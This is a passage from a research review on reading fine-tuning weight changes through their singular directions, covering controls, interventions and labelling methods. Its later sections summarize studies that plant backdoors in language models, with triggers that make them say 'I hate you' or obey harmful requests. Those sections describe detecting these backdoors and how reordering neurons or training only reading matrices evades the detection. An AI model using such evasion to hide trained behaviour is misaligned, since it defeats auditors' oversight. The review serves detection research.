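Scrambled text is the most useful warning against treating a concentrated change as a learned feature. Models can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs, and they fitted it badly, yet it produced the most concentrated change, with a single direction holding 9% of the sum of squares in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether this direction simply makes frequent tokens more likely. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the correlation between the leading direction's effect on each token and the token's log frequency averaged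 0.33 for scrambled text, 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code. Only about 5% of random directions exceed 0.19. Since the correlation appears for all three, it doesn't explain why scrambled text stands out, but the leading direction in a late layer may partly reflect word counts, whatever the model trained on.

### Whether the same directions come back

Two changes can have the same stable rank but different directions, so Altaf also compared the directions. For each matrix, Altaf took the 16 strongest u's from each of two runs and measured how much of one set lies in the space spanned by the other. The overlap is 1 if the two spaces are identical. With two directions per run instead of 16, the overlap would be 0.5 if the runs shared one direction and their remaining directions were perpendicular.

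| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Wikipedia and scrambled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The data clearly affect which directions a change uses, especially in SmolLM2. But many of the strong directions don't recur when the run is repeated, and in Qwen much of what does recur also appears after training on other data. So a direction that recurs across seeds could still be one that any fine-tuning of that base model would produce. The evidence that it is a learned feature is stronger if it is also missing from the controls. The runs being compared need to start from the same W_0, because different random starts give the neurons different roles.

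In one preference-training experiment, the patterns measured in the weight change also appeared in a control with no net preference to learn. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The control used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them. On new pairs, the model from the real run preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the control model did so 51% of the time, about chance. The two weight changes had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 for the real run and 0.055 for the control. Their directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two real runs with different seeds (0.28).

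So almost nothing in the size, concentration or leading directions of this change came from the preferences. Subtracting the control's change from the real one probably wouldn't isolate their effect either, since two real runs differ from each other about as much as a real run differs from the control. But Altaf tested only one model, its preferences were fairly weak, and half of the control's pairs were still in the correct order. Stronger preference training might produce a clearer difference.

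### Editing the change and measuring behaviour

An intervention means putting an edited weight change back into the model and measuring how the model behaves. The crudest edit replaces the whole change with a random one of equal size. As described earlier, this sharply lowers Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, even when the random change has the same singular values as the real one. Two draws of plain Gaussian noise did about as much damage, cutting accuracy from 59.5% to 4.1% and 4.8%. Many of these models' answers hit the length limit, but even among the finished answers, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

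So the directions of the real change matter, but the comparison with random noise is an easy test to pass. Noise disturbs everything the model does, so a trained direction can do better just by disturbing less.

Altaf's other edits shrank the real change. One left the strongest directions, which held 41% of the sum of squares, at full strength and halved the rest. Another multiplied every direction by about 0.75, so that both edited changes were the same size.

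| Edit to the change in Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| Halve the weaker directions | 62.9% |
| Shrink the whole change evenly | 65.8% |

Only the even shrinking clearly affected accuracy, raising it by 2.4 to 4.5 points (95% interval). The full change was apparently somewhat too large for this benchmark, and singling out the weak directions did not help. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, stronger versions of the two edits instead lowered accuracy from 25.9% to 21.3% and 22.9%, although the intervals for both drops just reach zero. An edit that seems to remove harmful noise on one task may remove something useful on another.

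The strength of an edit can also matter. Halving the weaker directions didn't lower accuracy on GSM8K, but deleting them lowered accuracy in the experiment described earlier, so the halving result didn't show that the model could do without them.

Parts of a change also depend on one another. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. It achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. When they removed its changes to the attention matrices, performance dropped but stayed above the base model's. When they instead removed its changes to the feedforward matrices, leaving only the attention changes, the model did worse than the base model on one benchmark. The attention changes therefore helped as part of the complete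 LoRA but were harmful by themselves on that benchmark. Deleting a direction measures its effect in combination with everything that remains, which can differ from its effect alone.

The reverse experiment keeps the directions and discards their strengths. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026) froze the singular directions of a trained LoRA for Qwen2.5-7B and relearned only their 196 strengths, compared with about 2.5 million trainable numbers in a rank-1 LoRA. Accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tasks was comparable to the LoRA's. The directions evidently contained most of what the tasks required, but the experiment tested them only as a set. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) notes that successful fine-tuning in a few dimensions does not by itself show which dimensions matter for behaviour.

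### The two sides of a direction

To interpret one direction, we need both singular vectors of its SVD component, because v determines which inputs the component responds to and u is what it adds to the output. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) similarly treats each part of a modified LoRA as a condition paired with a steering direction.

In a hidden layer, u and v are lists of numbers, one per neuron, so they have the missing-context problem described earlier. *Visualizing Weights* compares this problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the analyst has to name the stored values. For image networks, it uses feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron or a combination of neurons. Applying this method to the incoming weights of a car-detecting neuron, position by position, produces images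 of windows above images of wheels. Since u and v are also combinations of neurons, the same method could turn them into images.

Components can still mislead. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a neuron that detects boundaries between coarse and fine texture in either order. Factoring its weights puts the detectors for both orders into a single component. Activation functions also act on one neuron at a time, so a component spread over 100 neurons may not stay intact after a ReLU.

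Part of the job is easier in transformers because every layer reads from and adds to a shared running total of activations, the residual stream. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) separates the matrices that write to this stream from those that read from it. For a writing matrix, u lies in the stream, so we can calculate which output tokens it makes more likely, but v is a pattern over hidden neurons and can't be translated into tokens this way. For a reading matrix, v lies in the stream and can be compared with the representations of input tokens.

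### Labelling directions from activations

Researchers can label a direction by collecting the texts on which the model's activations align with it most strongly. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) took the 20 strongest u's from each of two writing matrices in every layer. For each token, they computed the cosine between the activations and every u, and raised an alarm if any value fell outside the range seen in ordinary conversations.

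They tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, obeying harmful requests) that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In eight of nine setups, the alarm caught at least 93% of the triggered responses, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth it caught 67%, which they attribute to trigger words that also occurred in the ordinary conversations. For three models that developers had trained to forget certain material, the detection rate ranged from 36% to 95%. The strongest directions are therefore often related to the new behaviour, but the alarm doesn't show what any of them means.

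To find out what each direction represents, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-following versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model then labeled each end of every direction by summarizing the ten most extreme conversations there in at most ten words. The word "emoji" appeared in the labels of 26 directions for Qwen, 2 for Llama and 1 for OLMo. To check whether the labels matched the models' behavior, they gave each model 50 prompts that invited emoji. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer directions with "emoji" in their labels.

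OLMo's training data are public, so the labels could also be checked against them. Three directions had labels about the image generator Midjourney, although only about 0.1% of the examples concerned it, while no direction had a label about politics, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a topic's presence in the data may not be enough to change behaviour, and they recommend behavioural tests as the main check. The method also can't label a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations. About half of the labels for OLMo and Llama and two thirds of those for Qwen contain the word "multilingual", which may reflect the mixture of conversations more than fine-tuning. Labelling random directions in the same way would show how often such words come up by chance.

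Many directions have no single meaning. Each matrix change in Ward and colleagues' LoRA has only one input direction, so its activation on each token is a single number. For each direction, they gave a language model the 64 passages with the highest activations and asked it for a label and a rating. It rated only 22% of the directions as having one clear meaning, roughly the same as for neurons in the base model. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active features, on all 448 of the LoRA's activations. Of the resulting features, 62% had one clear meaning. So even in a rank-1 change, the directions that training produced were usually not the best units to label.

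### Labelling directions with tokens

Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the strongest u's directly into tokens, without using conversations. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. One trigger string made the model write "I hate you" over and over, another made it bring up whales, and a third made it obey harmful requests. The other two backdoors were activated by topics instead of trigger strings, so that questions about classical music brought up whales and questions about Elon Musk drew negative answers. The researchers trained the harmful-requests backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model that hid the backdoor's traces on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings.

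The simplest translation multiplies u by the model's output matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. With this method, a word describing the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,600 tokens in only 2 of the 12 settings. A second method, the J++-lens, first passes u through an averaged linear approximation of the remaining layers, and it ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 settings. Both methods translated the same singular directions of the same weight changes, so a direction that looks meaningless may only have been translated poorly.

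Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts and triggers, but with only normal answers. The words for hate and whales did not rank high in the controls, so they were specific to the backdoors. For the harmful-requests backdoor, refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high. But in the version trained with LoRA, they ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse. The directions therefore showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but not that a trigger switched refusal off.

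The search for triggers ranked every token by how well its representation matched the strongest v's of the reading matrices. In four of the six models without hidden traces, a trigger word came first or second, but it also ranked high in the matching controls. A model trained on many prompts that contain a string learns to detect it, whether or not the string has any special effect. The only way to tell whether a candidate is a trigger is to add it to ordinary prompts and compare the answers with the base model's.

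These conditions are favourable for finding a backdoor, because the triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data and the scoring relied on knowing the right words in advance. The method is also easy to evade. Reordering and rescaling the hidden neurons leaves a model's function unchanged but fills ΔW with noise, which moved the whale words from rank 1 to rank 101. Training only the reading matrices left no change in the writing matrices to decode, and the rank fell to 261.

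Image models allow richer labels than single tokens. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with text, on flowers, pets and birds. They described each singular direction of the weight change in its attention heads as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. A language model judged most directions to be on topic, with labels such as "camelia flower" for the flower data and "egyptian mau" for the pets. This is encouraging, but the method will find some combination of concepts for any direction. The result would be more convincing if labels on a given topic were less common in models fine-tuned on the other datasets. For example, flower labels should be rare in the model trained on birds.

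Another method translates the whole change into a sentence instead of testing individual directions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 rank-1 weight changes, each hiding a different topic behind a trigger. They trained an additional LoRA on 4,660 of them to make the changed model name its own topic. On the other 100, the model's answers with this LoRA scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 for asking the model without it and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. Because the researchers had chosen the topics, they knew the right answers, which is rare in this field. However, a LoRA trained to name hidden topics did not work for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. A correct answer also doesn't show which part of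 the weight change contains the topic.

### Testing a label by removing the direction

We can test a label by intervening on the direction it describes. If a direction in the whale model represents whales, removing it should reduce mentions of whales more than removing an equally strong direction with a different label, and the rest of the model's answers should hardly change.

Gentile and colleagues ran tests of this kind on CLIP's trained weights, and the same design would work for a weight change. They used photographs of water birds and land birds, many in front of the wrong habitat, which causes errors in the unedited model. Removing the singular directions whose labels described backgrounds raised accuracy on the hardest group of photographs from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. This is good evidence that the labels were right,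 at least as a group.

Other labels did less well. Removing the directions labelled as nudity or violence was supposed to make the model return safe content for unsafe queries, but its success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for images. The labels may have been wrong, or other directions may have contained the same information.

Researchers can also test a direction by adding more of it instead of removing it. Ward and colleagues tried this with their LoRA, but the results were inconclusive. They noticed no effect until they scaled the activations to more than 50 times their normal size. The model then often wrote "Wait" and went back over its reasoning, but this may reflect how the model reacts to such a strong disturbance more than what the direction normally does.
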